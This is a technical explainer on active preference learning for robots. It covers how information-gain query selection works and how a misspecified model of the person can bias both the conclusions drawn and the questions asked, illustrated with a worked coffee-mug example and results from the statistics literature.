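# Choosing preference questions, and deciding when to stop, with a wrong model of the person

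## How a learner asks for preferences and chooses the next question

In active preference learning, a machine learns what a person wants by showing them two or more options and asking which they prefer. It chooses each new question based on how much information the answer should provide. A typical example is a household robot learning to carry a mug of coffee. Its owner may want the mug kept upright, low over the table, and away from the laptop and people, but be unable to say how many centimetres of clearance from the laptop are worth a degree of tilt. The owner can far more easily watch two motions and point to the better one.

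Robots can also be taught through numerical ratings or demonstrations, but few people can put a number on how good a motion is, and steering an arm with many joints by hand is hard. People also do not always want a robot to behave as they demonstrate. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites research on autonomous driving in which people preferred a car that drove more timidly than they did. Comparisons avoid these problems, but the answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit of information, as much as the outcome of a fair coin toss, so a learner that asks at random may need hundreds of answers. Choosing questions well reduces that number, and so does stopping once further questions would add little.

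To choose the next question and decide when to stop, a learner needs to predict how the person will answer. It makes this prediction using a human model, a rule that the designer usually chooses before the first question. The procedure works only as well as this rule describes the person.

### The query loop

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the mug as one of their simulated tasks. A robot arm with seven joints carries a coffee cup across a workspace that contains a laptop and a person. The designer gives the robot a short list of measurable quantities, called features: the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup is. For any complete motion, or trajectory, the robot adds up each feature along the way. The reward of the trajectory, meaning how much the person likes it, is a weighted sum of these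 totals:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals, and w is the list of weights. The robot can compute Φ for any motion but does not know w, so it has to learn w to learn what the person wants. Doubling every weight would not change the person's ranking of motions, so researchers usually restrict w to a length of at most one.

The robot begins with a probability distribution over w, often a uniform one, and then goes round a loop:

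1. It selects a preference query, a set of two or more trajectories, and shows them to the person.
2. The person picks one.
3. For every candidate w, the robot computes how probable that pick was according to the human model, and shifts probability towards the candidates that made it likely. The result is the posterior.
4. It uses the posterior to select the next query.

The human model in the third step is nearly always some version of one formula. For two trajectories A and B it reads:

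P(person picks A | w) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

Roboticists call this the Boltzmann rule, and statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. When β, the rationality coefficient, is 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person picks the better option almost every time. The probability of picking the better option depends on β multiplied by the difference in reward. A product of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%. Some papers replace the exponential with the normal distribution, which has much the same effect. Under both versions, people err more when the options are close, and nothing except the difference in reward affects how often they err.

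The update in the third step is Bayes' theorem:

P(w | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) · P(w)

where Q is the query and q the answer. Suppose the robot considers only two rewards. Under reward A the person cares mostly about the laptop, and under reward B mostly about keeping hot coffee away from people. The robot shows one path that stays clear of the laptop and passes close to a person, and another path that does the opposite. The human model predicts that someone with reward A picks the first path with probability 0.9, and someone with reward B with probability 0.1. If the robot started at even odds and the person picks the first path, the posterior puts 90% on reward A. A second question of the same strength, with an answer that points the same way, raises this to 98.8%.

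Multiplying the evidence like this is valid only if the answers are independent of each other once the reward is fixed. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the reward weights. This assumption fails if a person misjudges distances the same way in every video.

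In practice, w can take infinitely many values, so learners approximate the posterior with a sample of perhaps a hundred values, drawn so that more probable values appear more often. They then replace each average over w with an average over the sample.

### Expected information gain

To choose a question the learner needs a score for each candidate. The usual score is the expected information gain, and it rests on entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

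h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It equals 1 when the outcomes are equally likely, 0.469 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one outcome is certain.

One way to write the expected information gain is as the average fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward:

gain(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)]

H(w) is the entropy of the current distribution over rewards. The second term is the entropy left after the answer, averaged over the possible answers in proportion to how likely the learner takes each to be. The same quantity has another form:

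gain(Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, w)]

Now the first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer if the reward were known, averaged over the rewards the learner still considers. The two expressions agree because both equal the mutual information between the answer and the reward, which is symmetric. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this rearrangement to make the calculation practical. The original form requires a new posterior for every candidate question and every possible answer, while the rearranged form needs only the current posterior and the entropies of a few answer probabilities. Houlsby and colleagues also described the best question as one whose answer the learner is unsure of overall, even though each candidate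 reward, taken alone, makes one answer very likely.

In the mug example, the two rewards are equally likely before the question, so H(w) is 1 bit. Whichever path the person picks, the posterior becomes 0.9 against 0.1, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The first form therefore gives a gain of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The second form uses the uncertainty about the answer. The person picks the first path with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, so this uncertainty is 1 bit. It would be 0.469 bits if the reward were known, whichever of the two it was, so the gain is again 0.531 bits.

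That 0.469 is not a measurement of anyone's hesitation. Written out, the uncertainty of a person with reward w is

H(q | Q, w) = −Σ P(q | Q, w) log₂ P(q | Q, w)

with the sum running over the possible answers, and P(q | Q, w) is the human model itself. Nothing else enters. The average over w uses the posterior, but the learner built the posterior by feeding earlier answers through the same human model. So the second term, which is supposed to keep the robot from asking questions that people cannot answer reliably, comes wholly from the designer's assumption about how people answer. Changing the assumption changes which questions count as easy, without any change in the person.

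### From volume removal to information gain

Robots were choosing preference queries by a different score before Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed information gain for the purpose. The idea of scoring measurements by information is decades older, but their paper is the origin of the method in its present form for robots that learn rewards from comparisons. The score it set out to replace, volume removal, favours the question whose answer should on average strike the most probability from the learner's distribution before rescaling. For two options it reduces to

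score(Q) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over all the rewards still in play. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever both answers are equally likely on average, and the reason for the even split makes no difference.

When a question offers two identical trajectories, the predicted probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 under every reward, so the answer teaches the learner nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this trivial query is nevertheless a global optimum of volume removal for any number of options. Its information gain is zero, the lowest possible value, because information gain subtracts the modelled person's uncertainty about the answer from the learner's, and here the two are equal. The table shows the calculations for four questions about the mug, with rewards A and B equally likely beforehand.

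| Question | Chance of picking the first option under A, under B | Learner's uncertainty about the answer | Modelled person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical paths | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Laptop against person | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a far larger contrast | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Upright cup against a slightly tilted one | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.18 |

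Volume removal cannot separate the first three rows. It had still worked tolerably in practice, and Bıyık and colleagues' explanation is that the optimisation is hard, so the software tends to get stuck on some other question before it reaches the useless one. Near-identical options remained a problem. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, and volume removal leads it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The answer would halve the range if the person could discriminate perfectly, but an ordinary person cannot see the difference between the two speeds.

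They compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear dynamical system, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot tossing a capsule into baskets, and Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, reaching among obstacles. For each comparison, they drew 100 true rewards at random and let the learner choose from 500,000 ready-made questions. They measured progress by the average alignment between the learned and true weights, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The learner improved faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions it selected, most clearly among the early ones, though only slightly fewer than to random questions. Adding an "About Equal" answer helped both methods and did not change their ranking. The simulated users all answered by the kind of rules the learner assumed, so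 these results concern efficiency when the human model is right.

The user studies are better evidence about people. Fifteen participants worked with the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. At the end of each simulation they watched two trajectories, one optimised for each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one from information gain. These findings are limited because participants first ranked the features in plain language, which was meant to make their answers more consistent, and because the comparison was with volume removal, whose weakness was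 already known. The studies therefore show that questions chosen with the Boltzmann rule were easier and more useful than questions chosen without regard to ease, but not that the rule described participants' answers well.

Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot chooses greedily, looking one question ahead. In the later journal article, Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the 2019 paper's guarantee that the greedy sequence would come close to the best one. Information gain has diminishing returns over a fixed list of questions, but not along every path of answers, which the proof also requires. The 2019 paper also contains a theorem on when to stop, which compares the gain from the best remaining question with the penalty for asking it.

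Bıyık and colleagues' method relies on a cognitive model of the person to identify which questions they can answer with confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the method is "limited by the accuracy of this model" and leave learning and personalising the model to future work.

### The criterion in 2026

Seven years later, researchers mostly still choose questions by information gain and change other parts of the method. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe information gain as the state of the art for rewards with few parameters, and extend it to neural networks by tracking uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters. They compared five learning methods on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. Information gain was the only selection score they tried that chose questions at least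 as good as random ones for all five methods. The answers in those tests came from the Bradley–Terry rule, which the learners also assumed. None of the five methods fitted answers from crowd workers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which no single reward can represent.

In the mug study, Merker and colleagues call selection by information gain the standard baseline. Their own method uses the same score but changes the starting distribution. The robot first receives demonstrations, detects which features the demonstrator neglected, and discards what it had inferred about them. Information gain then selects questions about those features. Across 20 simulated configurations, this method beat the baseline by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, the new starting distribution improved the learned reward, and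 so did a spoken-language hint, such as a request to focus on the distance to the person.

A hint also changes the learner's model of the person. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient, and after a hint they set the coefficient of every unmentioned feature to zero, as if the person now ignored the laptop. Focusing on the named feature did not suit some participants. One was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another liked balancing the features. A participant who still considers the laptop answers by a different rule from the one in the learner's model.

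Two other 2026 papers also choose questions by information gain. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples diverse candidate rewards from the posterior, computes the best trajectory for each, and shows the person the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search also varies the surroundings, such as by replacing grass with gravel on a delivery robot's route, to find scenes in which the candidate rewards disagree more. *CRED* models the person using the Boltzmann rule with a linear reward. *GUIDE* (2026) asks questions in natural language. It generates a candidate from each of several question types, selects the one with the highest expected information gain, and uses a language model to put it into words.

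Information gain has also drawn criticism unrelated to the human model. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random questions needed 958 answers to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, information gain needed 563, and a newer rule that targets unresolved boundaries between preferences needed 413. The paper's explanation is that when there are many outcomes to weigh, information gain can focus on disagreements between candidate rewards in regions where the data provide little information. The newer rule still includes information gain as one component.

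*Improving through Interaction* (2026), where people rank sets of robot behaviours, raises a different complaint. Near the end of learning, the most informative set consists of behaviours that the current best estimate rates as equally good, and these need not be good ones. The user sees no progress although the estimate is improving. The claim that information gain asks easy questions holds early on, when the candidates still differ widely, which is also when the 2019 simulations found the clearest drop in wrong answers. The formula explains why later questions are harder. Once the posterior is narrow, all remaining candidates predict nearly the same answer, so the learner can be unsure of the answer only where the modelled person is unsure too.

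### What it means for the human model to be wrong

The dependence on a correct model was known long before robots asked people about their preferences. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three criteria for choosing measurements by their expected information. He warned that all three assume the set of hypotheses is correct, and that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

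A human model is misspecified when no reward that the learner considers reproduces the person's real answer probabilities. General work on learning from chosen data, such as the survey *Active Learning* (2020), calls the corresponding situation non-realizable: the process that generates the data lies outside the set of hypotheses. Misspecification differs from ignorance. A learner with a sound model and three answers is merely uncertain, and more answers will help. If the model is misspecified, the true description of the person is not on the list, and no number of answers can put it there. The fault can lie in several places:

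- **Noise level:** the person errs more or less often than the rationality coefficient implies, or errs at different rates on different questions.
- **Missing features:** the person cares about something that the designer left out, such as the noise of the arm, or combines the features in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.
- **Assumed options:** the person is choosing from a different set than the learner supposes, for example when "about equal" is the honest answer and the robot accepts only A or B.
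- **Systematic biases:** the person departs from the reward in a consistent direction, as with the risk-averse and risk-seeking habits that Bıyık and colleagues mention in their journal article.

Under misspecification there is still a best-fitting reward, the one in the learner's set whose predictions come closest to the person's real answers on a given mix of questions. Formally, it maximises the average of log P(q | Q, w), where the questions Q come from that mix and the answers q come from the real person. The best-fitting reward can change with the mix even when the person's wishes don't. Suppose the robot shows its videos from two cameras. From the side, the mug's tilt is easy to see, and the owner picks the more upright carry 95% of the time. From above, the tilt is hard to see, and the owner picks the more upright carry only 65% of the time. The features don't record which camera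 was used, so every candidate reward predicts the same percentage for both views. If half the questions use each camera, the best-fitting reward predicts 80%. If nine in ten use the side view, it predicts 92%.

A learner is overconfident when the probabilities it gives its conclusions are higher than the rate at which they prove correct. In the earlier example with two equally likely rewards and predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose that real owners pick the option favoured by their own reward only 70% of the time. After one answer, the posterior puts 90% on one of the rewards, but over many owners that reward is the right one in only 70% of cases. The learner calculates that the answer gave it 0.531 bits of information, when it actually gave 0.119.

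Measuring overconfidence requires a record of how often conclusions turn out right. Zhou and Biyik apply two common measures to predicted answers, since answers are what an experimenter can observe. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. A learner can be well calibrated about answers without being well calibrated about the reward. If the test videos all come from the side camera, for example, it can predict the owner's answers accurately but have no sound basis for what it will conclude from the overhead view.

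## How a wrong model of the person steers the questions

A learner that selects its own questions uses its model of the person both to interpret each answer and to predict which question will be worth asking next. A wrong model can therefore bias both the conclusions and the choice of data, which Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) call a "double impact" in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. Errors in the choice of data are harder to find afterwards. Someone with a better model can reinterpret the recorded answers, but if the wrong model also selected the questions, the answers that would have revealed the mistake may not exist.

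### A robot that never asks about the laptop

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. Its designer has allowed for two possible rewards, one for speed and one for smoothness. The owner cares only about keeping the coffee away from the laptop, and picks the path farther from it 90% of the time, however else the paths differ. The robot's model of the owner is misspecified because it has no feature for distance from the laptop.

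The robot starts with even odds and can ask three questions:

- **Question A** offers a fast path and a smooth one, and the smooth path happens to run farther from the laptop. The human model predicts that someone who wants smoothness picks the smooth path with probability 0.9, and someone who wants speed with probability 0.1.
- **Question B** also offers a fast path and a smooth one, but here the smooth path runs nearer the laptop. The two paths differ less in speed and smoothness, so the predictions are 0.8 and 0.2.
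- **Question C** offers two paths that are equally fast and equally smooth, one of them farther from the laptop. Under both rewards the prediction is 0.5.

Question A has the same predicted answers as the laptop-against-person question in the previous section, so its expected information gain is again 0.531 bits. For B it is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, and for C it is 0, so the robot asks A. The owner will probably pick the smooth path, because it is farther from the laptop. If so, the robot multiplies the odds of smoothness by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The table shows what happens if the owner keeps giving the same answer.

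| "Smooth" answers to A | Odds of smoothness to speed | Value of A (bits) | Value of B (bits) | Value of C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.211 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0016 | 0 |

Suppose the designer limits how often the robot bothers the owner by having it ask a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.01 bits from the answer. After three "smooth" answers, no question meets this threshold, and the robot stops. The probability of getting those three answers is 0.9³ = 0.729. The robot then puts 99.86% probability on smoothness and has asked neither B nor C.

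Less consistent answers only make the robot ask more questions. Each "fast" answer divides the odds by 9, and the robot keeps asking A until one kind of answer leads the other by three. It never asks B, because under the human model B is a noisier version of A, so A scores higher at every posterior. Over all possible sequences, the robot asks about 3.7 questions on average and settles on smoothness 729 times out of 730.

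The conclusion does no damage while the laptop stays where it is, because the owner likes the smooth path anyway. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, the robot faces the choice in question B. It estimates about an 80% probability that the owner prefers the smooth path, but the true probability is 10%.

Neither more answers to A nor a more careful analysis of them would help, because an owner who really wanted smoothness would also pick the smooth path in A 90% of the time. The two owners differ only on B and C. In B, the owner who wants smoothness would pick the smooth path 80% of the time, and this owner would pick it 10% of the time. In C, the owner who wants smoothness would pick the farther path 50% of the time, and this owner would pick it 90% of the time.

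### Why a decisive question can score zero

C scores zero, as two identical paths do, because every hypothesis on the learner's list gives the same probabilities for the answers. The score does not depend on whether those probabilities are correct.

A single answer to C would prove little, since a coin toss would produce it half the time. But a question can have zero information gain even when one of its answers would be strong evidence against every hypothesis. Suppose question D offers one path that is faster and smoother but brushes past the laptop, and another that is slow and jerky but keeps well clear. If both hypotheses give the first path a probability of 0.99, D has zero information gain. Yet this owner picks the second path 90% of the time. That answer has a 1-in-100 chance under either hypothesis, and two in a row have a 1-in-10,000 chance.

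If someone asked the owner question D anyway, the answer would not change the posterior. Bayes' theorem would multiply the probability of each hypothesis by 0.01 and then rescale the two to add up to one, which cancels the 0.01. But the 0.01 is the evidence that something is wrong with the whole list of hypotheses, and a learner that keeps only the posterior discards it.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that this blind spot can arise with only two experiments. According to the current theory, the results of the first experiment scatter around an unknown number θ, and the results of the second scatter around zero. The theory is right about the first experiment, but the results of the second actually scatter around a number other than zero. A policy that looks one step ahead and maximises information about θ always runs the first experiment, because the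 second gives no information about θ, so the policy never observes the error.

In automated scientific discovery, every candidate theory may omit the same mechanism. On 400 simulated systems, choosing experiments by the disagreement between candidates recovered the true mechanism in 57.75% of cases. Spreading experiments evenly over the possibilities did so in 47%, and a policy that proposed each change to the theory together with an experiment to test it did so in 89.5%. Disagreement between wrong candidates is therefore still somewhat useful for choosing experiments, but it cannot reveal an assumption that they all share.

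Designers sometimes create zero-value questions on purpose. In the method of Merker and colleagues, a language model uses the task description to estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The robot then concentrates the weights of the probably irrelevant features near zero, such as the distance to an apple on the table in the coffee task. This saves questions if the language model is right, but if the owner does care where the apple is, the robot has almost no reason to ask about it. When the robot also tells the person which features to focus on, a question comparing two paths that agree on those features gives exactly zero information.

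### What random questions would change

Suppose the robot instead draws 30 questions at random and happens to get ten of each kind. The owner picks the path farther from the laptop in nine of the ten questions of each kind.

| Question | Answer counted | Observed, out of 10 | Expected if the owner wants smoothness | Expected if the owner wants speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smooth path | 9 | 9 | 1 |
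| B | Smooth path | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| C | Farther path | 9 | 5 | 5 |

These counts clearly fit neither hypothesis. If the owner wanted smoothness, the probability of at most one "smooth" answer in ten to question B would be about 4 in a million. If the owner wanted speed, the answers to A would be even less likely.

The posterior doesn't show this. The answers to A multiply the odds of smoothness by 9⁸, the answers to B divide them by 4⁸, and the answers to C leave them unchanged. The final odds are 657 to 1, which puts 99.85% on smoothness, almost the same as after three answers to A. The answers to random questions contain the contradiction, but the robot still settles on whichever wrong reward fits best. To make use of the contradiction, someone has to compare the answers with the predictions, which is the purpose of the audit questions described in a later section.

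### Where a misspecified posterior ends up

The general result is 60 years old. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values, whether or not any of them is true. These are the values with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The divergence measures the average penalty, in bits if the logarithm has base 2, for predicting with the wrong probabilities. For preference questions it is

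D(w) = Σ_Q m(Q) Σ_q P*(q | Q) log₂ [P*(q | Q) / P(q | Q, w)]

Here m(Q) is the share of question Q in the mix, P* gives the person's real answer probabilities, and P gives the human model's. The reward with the smallest D is the best-fitting reward. As answers accumulate, the log odds between two rewards grow in proportion to the difference in their D, so the posterior approaches certainty even if both fit badly.

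For the robot with the mug, the penalties are:

| Question | Penalty for smoothness (bits) | Penalty for speed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.54 |
| B | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The answers favor smoothness if the robot asks only A, and speed if it asks only B. With an equal mix, they favor smoothness by an average of 0.31 bits per question. If the robot asks B more than about 1.6 times as often as A, the posterior approaches certainty that the owner wants speed. As with the two camera views, the best fit changes with the mix of questions even though the owner's wishes stay the same.

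At the tipping point both rewards fit equally well, and the posterior would keep shifting between them indefinitely. Berk anticipated such cases, in which the limiting set may contain several points and the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. It also showed how fast the posterior concentrates, which depends on how much prior probability lies near the best-fitting point and on how complex the model is. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) showed that the learner can also misjudge how precisely it has located the best-fitting value. In the paper's example, the model assumes that measurements have a variance of 1. If the real variance is 9, an interval to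 which the learner gives 95% probability contains the best-fitting value only 49% of the time. With other variances, this percentage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 100.

These theorems mostly assume that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. This holds when questions are drawn at random from a fixed mix, but not when they depend on earlier answers. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by examples that concentration needs further assumptions even in the simpler setting. It offers only a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but differ in distribution.

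Economists have studied the case where the learner's own actions generate its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, consider a monopolist who assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If the real demand curve bends, the best-fitting line depends on the prices the monopolist has charged, and those prices depend on the line. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to an action that is best given the belief, where the belief is the best fit to the data that action produces. Beliefs still depend on actions even if the monopolist experiments regularly. The robot with the mug is in a similar loop, although it asks questions to learn rather than to make a profit. Asking A makes smoothness the best fit, and A remains the highest-scoring question whatever the posterior.

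### Misread answers, selected samples and missing checks

Three things go wrong for this robot, and they can occur separately.

A robot with a wrong model of the person misreads their answers. When the owner picks the fast path in B to protect the laptop, the robot quadruples the odds it gives to the speed hypothesis. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same error with physical corrections. A person pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. Keeping track of uncertainty does not prevent this, because the robot is uncertain only about which of its hypotheses is correct and assumes that one of them is.

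Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses how hard the person pushes the robot's arm. If a much gentler push would have lowered the arm just as far, the person probably meant something else, and the robot learns less from the correction. Picking one of two videos takes the same effort whatever the person's reason, so a single answer to a preference question can't be checked this way.

The selected sample determines which wrong reward the robot learns. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, illustrate this with data that follow the curve y = x². One learner fits a multiple of x² and another fits a straight line. When both see points from only part of the range, the first learner still predicts well everywhere, but the straight line predicts much worse over the whole range than one fitted to representative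 points. Sloman and colleagues study this active learning bias, which is the prediction error that training on selected data adds to that of the best-fitting model.

This bias can arise even when the learner doesn't react to the answers. In linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative measurements depend only on the model and the starting distribution, so an experimenter could choose them all in advance. Sloman and colleagues' simulations still showed the bias when the model was wrong. Selection can also help by chance, because the errors from a particular sample sometimes offset the model's errors, as Tang and colleagues point out.

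Finally, the robot lacks the evidence that would test its model as a whole, which may require comparing answers to different questions. Smoothness fits the answers to A perfectly, and speed fits the answers to B to within 0.05 bits, so neither question alone gives much sign that the model is wrong. When the robot asks both equally often, even the better hypothesis has a penalty of 0.83 bits a question. Ma and colleagues calculate a similar case, in which one shared parameter has to explain two experiments whose true averages are two standard deviations apart. If a fraction w of the trials goes to one experiment, the detectable mismatch is 2w(1 − w), which is zero when all the trials go to one experiment and largest when they are split evenly.

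Random questions remove the bias that selection introduces and provide evidence for a check, but the robot still misreads the answers. In a home where the laptop never moves, question A is representative of the choices the robot will face. Selection then doesn't reduce accuracy, but the robot still lacks the check, which matters once someone moves the laptop.

### When choosing questions does no harm

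Statisticians have long worried that choosing data by looking at earlier data might itself distort the conclusions. MacKay dealt with this in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*: a Bayesian learner that uses all its data need not correct for how it chose them. With the choice of questions included, the posterior is

P(w | data) ∝ P(w) · Π P(qᵢ | Qᵢ, w) · Π P(Qᵢ | earlier questions and answers)

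The last product does not contain w, because the learner chooses each question without knowing the reward. The product is therefore the same for every candidate reward and cancels.

The cancellation works for wrong models too, so it does not by itself make selection safe. Selection is harmless when some reward reproduces the person's real answer probabilities on *every* question. That reward has a penalty of zero on each question, so it is the best fit under any mix. Likewise, in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a model counts as correctly specified only if a single parameter matches the true distribution for every action the agent can take. Smoothness passes this test on question A but fails it on B and C.

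When the model is well specified, the theory favours active selection. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) proves that choosing the most informative next question leads to the true parameter under mild conditions, and that in the long run this is in a certain sense as good as any other way of choosing. An unrepresentative sample needs no special treatment either, because ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal in the worst case even if the training inputs differ from those in use, according to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023). The theory is less settled when the model is wrong. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the understanding of how shifted inputs interact with misspecification "fairly immature".

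Nothing in the robot's criterion favours smoothness, although its behaviour looks like confirmation bias, the human habit of seeking evidence for what one already thinks. Question A was a fair test between the two hypotheses, and an owner who wanted speed would have led the robot to the opposite conclusion just as quickly. Research on human reasoning has found that confirming behaviour can arise without any wish to confirm. In *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, Austerweil and Griffiths proved that if each hypothesis makes a single definite prediction, testing the current hypothesis's prediction maximises expected information gain. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, reach a related conclusion using a model based on quantum probability.

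Giving the robot more balanced starting odds would not help, because they were already even and C scores zero at any odds between speed and smoothness. Adding the missing hypothesis, that the owner wants distance from the laptop, does help even at a low probability, but the designer has to have thought of the laptop to add it. If the robot starts with 1% on that hypothesis, it asks A twice, gets two "smooth" answers, and then asks B, which is now worth 0.045 bits against 0.030 for A.

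## Experiments that pair adaptive questions with a wrong model

The robot that never asks about the laptop is an invented example, designed to fail. Measuring the harm more generally requires a person who answers by a known rule and two learners that both assume a different rule. One learner chooses its questions and the other asks at random. A wrong model predicts badly whatever the questions, so the random learner is needed to show how much of the error comes from choosing them. Sloman and colleagues ran this comparison on simulated data, first for regression and then for preferences.

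### Measuring active learning bias

Their measure starts from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what actually happened. They average the loss over the target distribution, meaning the situations in which the learner will have to make predictions:

active learning bias = (average loss after adaptive questions) / (average loss of the best-fitting model) − 1

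A bias of 0 means the learner predicts as well as its model allows, and a bias of 0.5 means its loss is 50% higher than the lowest loss its model allows.

Suppose that in the owner's home the smooth path runs nearer the laptop three times out of four, as in question B, and farther from it otherwise, as in question A. The best-fitting reward is then speed, with an average loss of 1.14 bits. The robot has asked only question A and is almost certain that the reward is smoothness, which has an average loss of 1.71 bits, so the bias is 0.50.

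If A, B and C come up equally often, the best-fitting reward is smoothness and the bias is almost zero. The robot still predicts poorly, losing 1.20 bits per choice, while always predicting 50% would lose only 1 bit. Active learning bias doesn't include the harm done by the model itself, because that harm affects the best-fitting model too.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

In the regression experiments, the data followed a quadratic curve plus random noise, with x between 0 and 100. One learner assumed a straight line, another a quadratic and a third a cubic. Only the straight line was misspecified, since a cubic can reproduce any quadratic by setting its x³ coefficient to zero. Each learner took 100 measurements, either at the most informative points or at random ones. Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 of these simulated experiments with new curves.

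With the quadratic and cubic models, adaptive measurement reduced the loss faster than random measurement, and both ended near the best achievable loss. With the straight-line model, adaptive measurement led to worse predictions than random measurement. The bias was larger when the line fitted worse, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the best-fitting line. The same relationship appeared when the learner assumed a quadratic but the true curve was cubic.

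Sloman and colleagues had expected this relationship, but for a reason that turned out not to apply. They supposed that a learner with a worse model would also be more mistaken about where to measure. In linear regression with a fixed noise level, that cannot happen. The expected information gain from measuring at x is

gain(x) = ½ log(σ² + φ(x) S φ(x)ᵀ) − log σ

where σ is the assumed noise, φ(x) lists the terms of the model (1 and x for a straight line), and S is the learner's uncertainty about the coefficients. Each measurement shrinks S by an amount that depends on where the learner measured and on σ, but not on the value it found. A learner that assumes a straight line therefore measures at the same points whether the true curve bends slightly or sharply. The bias grew with the misfit although the choice of measurements stayed the same.

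When fitting a straight line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends of the range. Suppose the truth is y = cx² over a range from 0 to L. Ignoring noise, a line through the two end points has a mean squared error of c²L⁴/30, while the best possible line has c²L⁴/180. The first error is six times the second for any c, and the gap between them grows with the square of c. The same unrepresentative measurements therefore add more error when the curve bends more. Sloman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simply confined the measurements to part of the range. So writing the whole list of preference questions in advance gives no protection if the list is unrepresentative.

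Assuming more noise almost eliminated the bias. When the learner assumed σ was 1,000 instead of the true 100, adaptive and random measurement ended with nearly the same loss. A larger σ also changes which measurements are most informative, so Sloman and colleagues repeated the test using the measurements chosen for σ = 100. The bias fell nearly as much, so the change in measurements was not the main reason for the drop.

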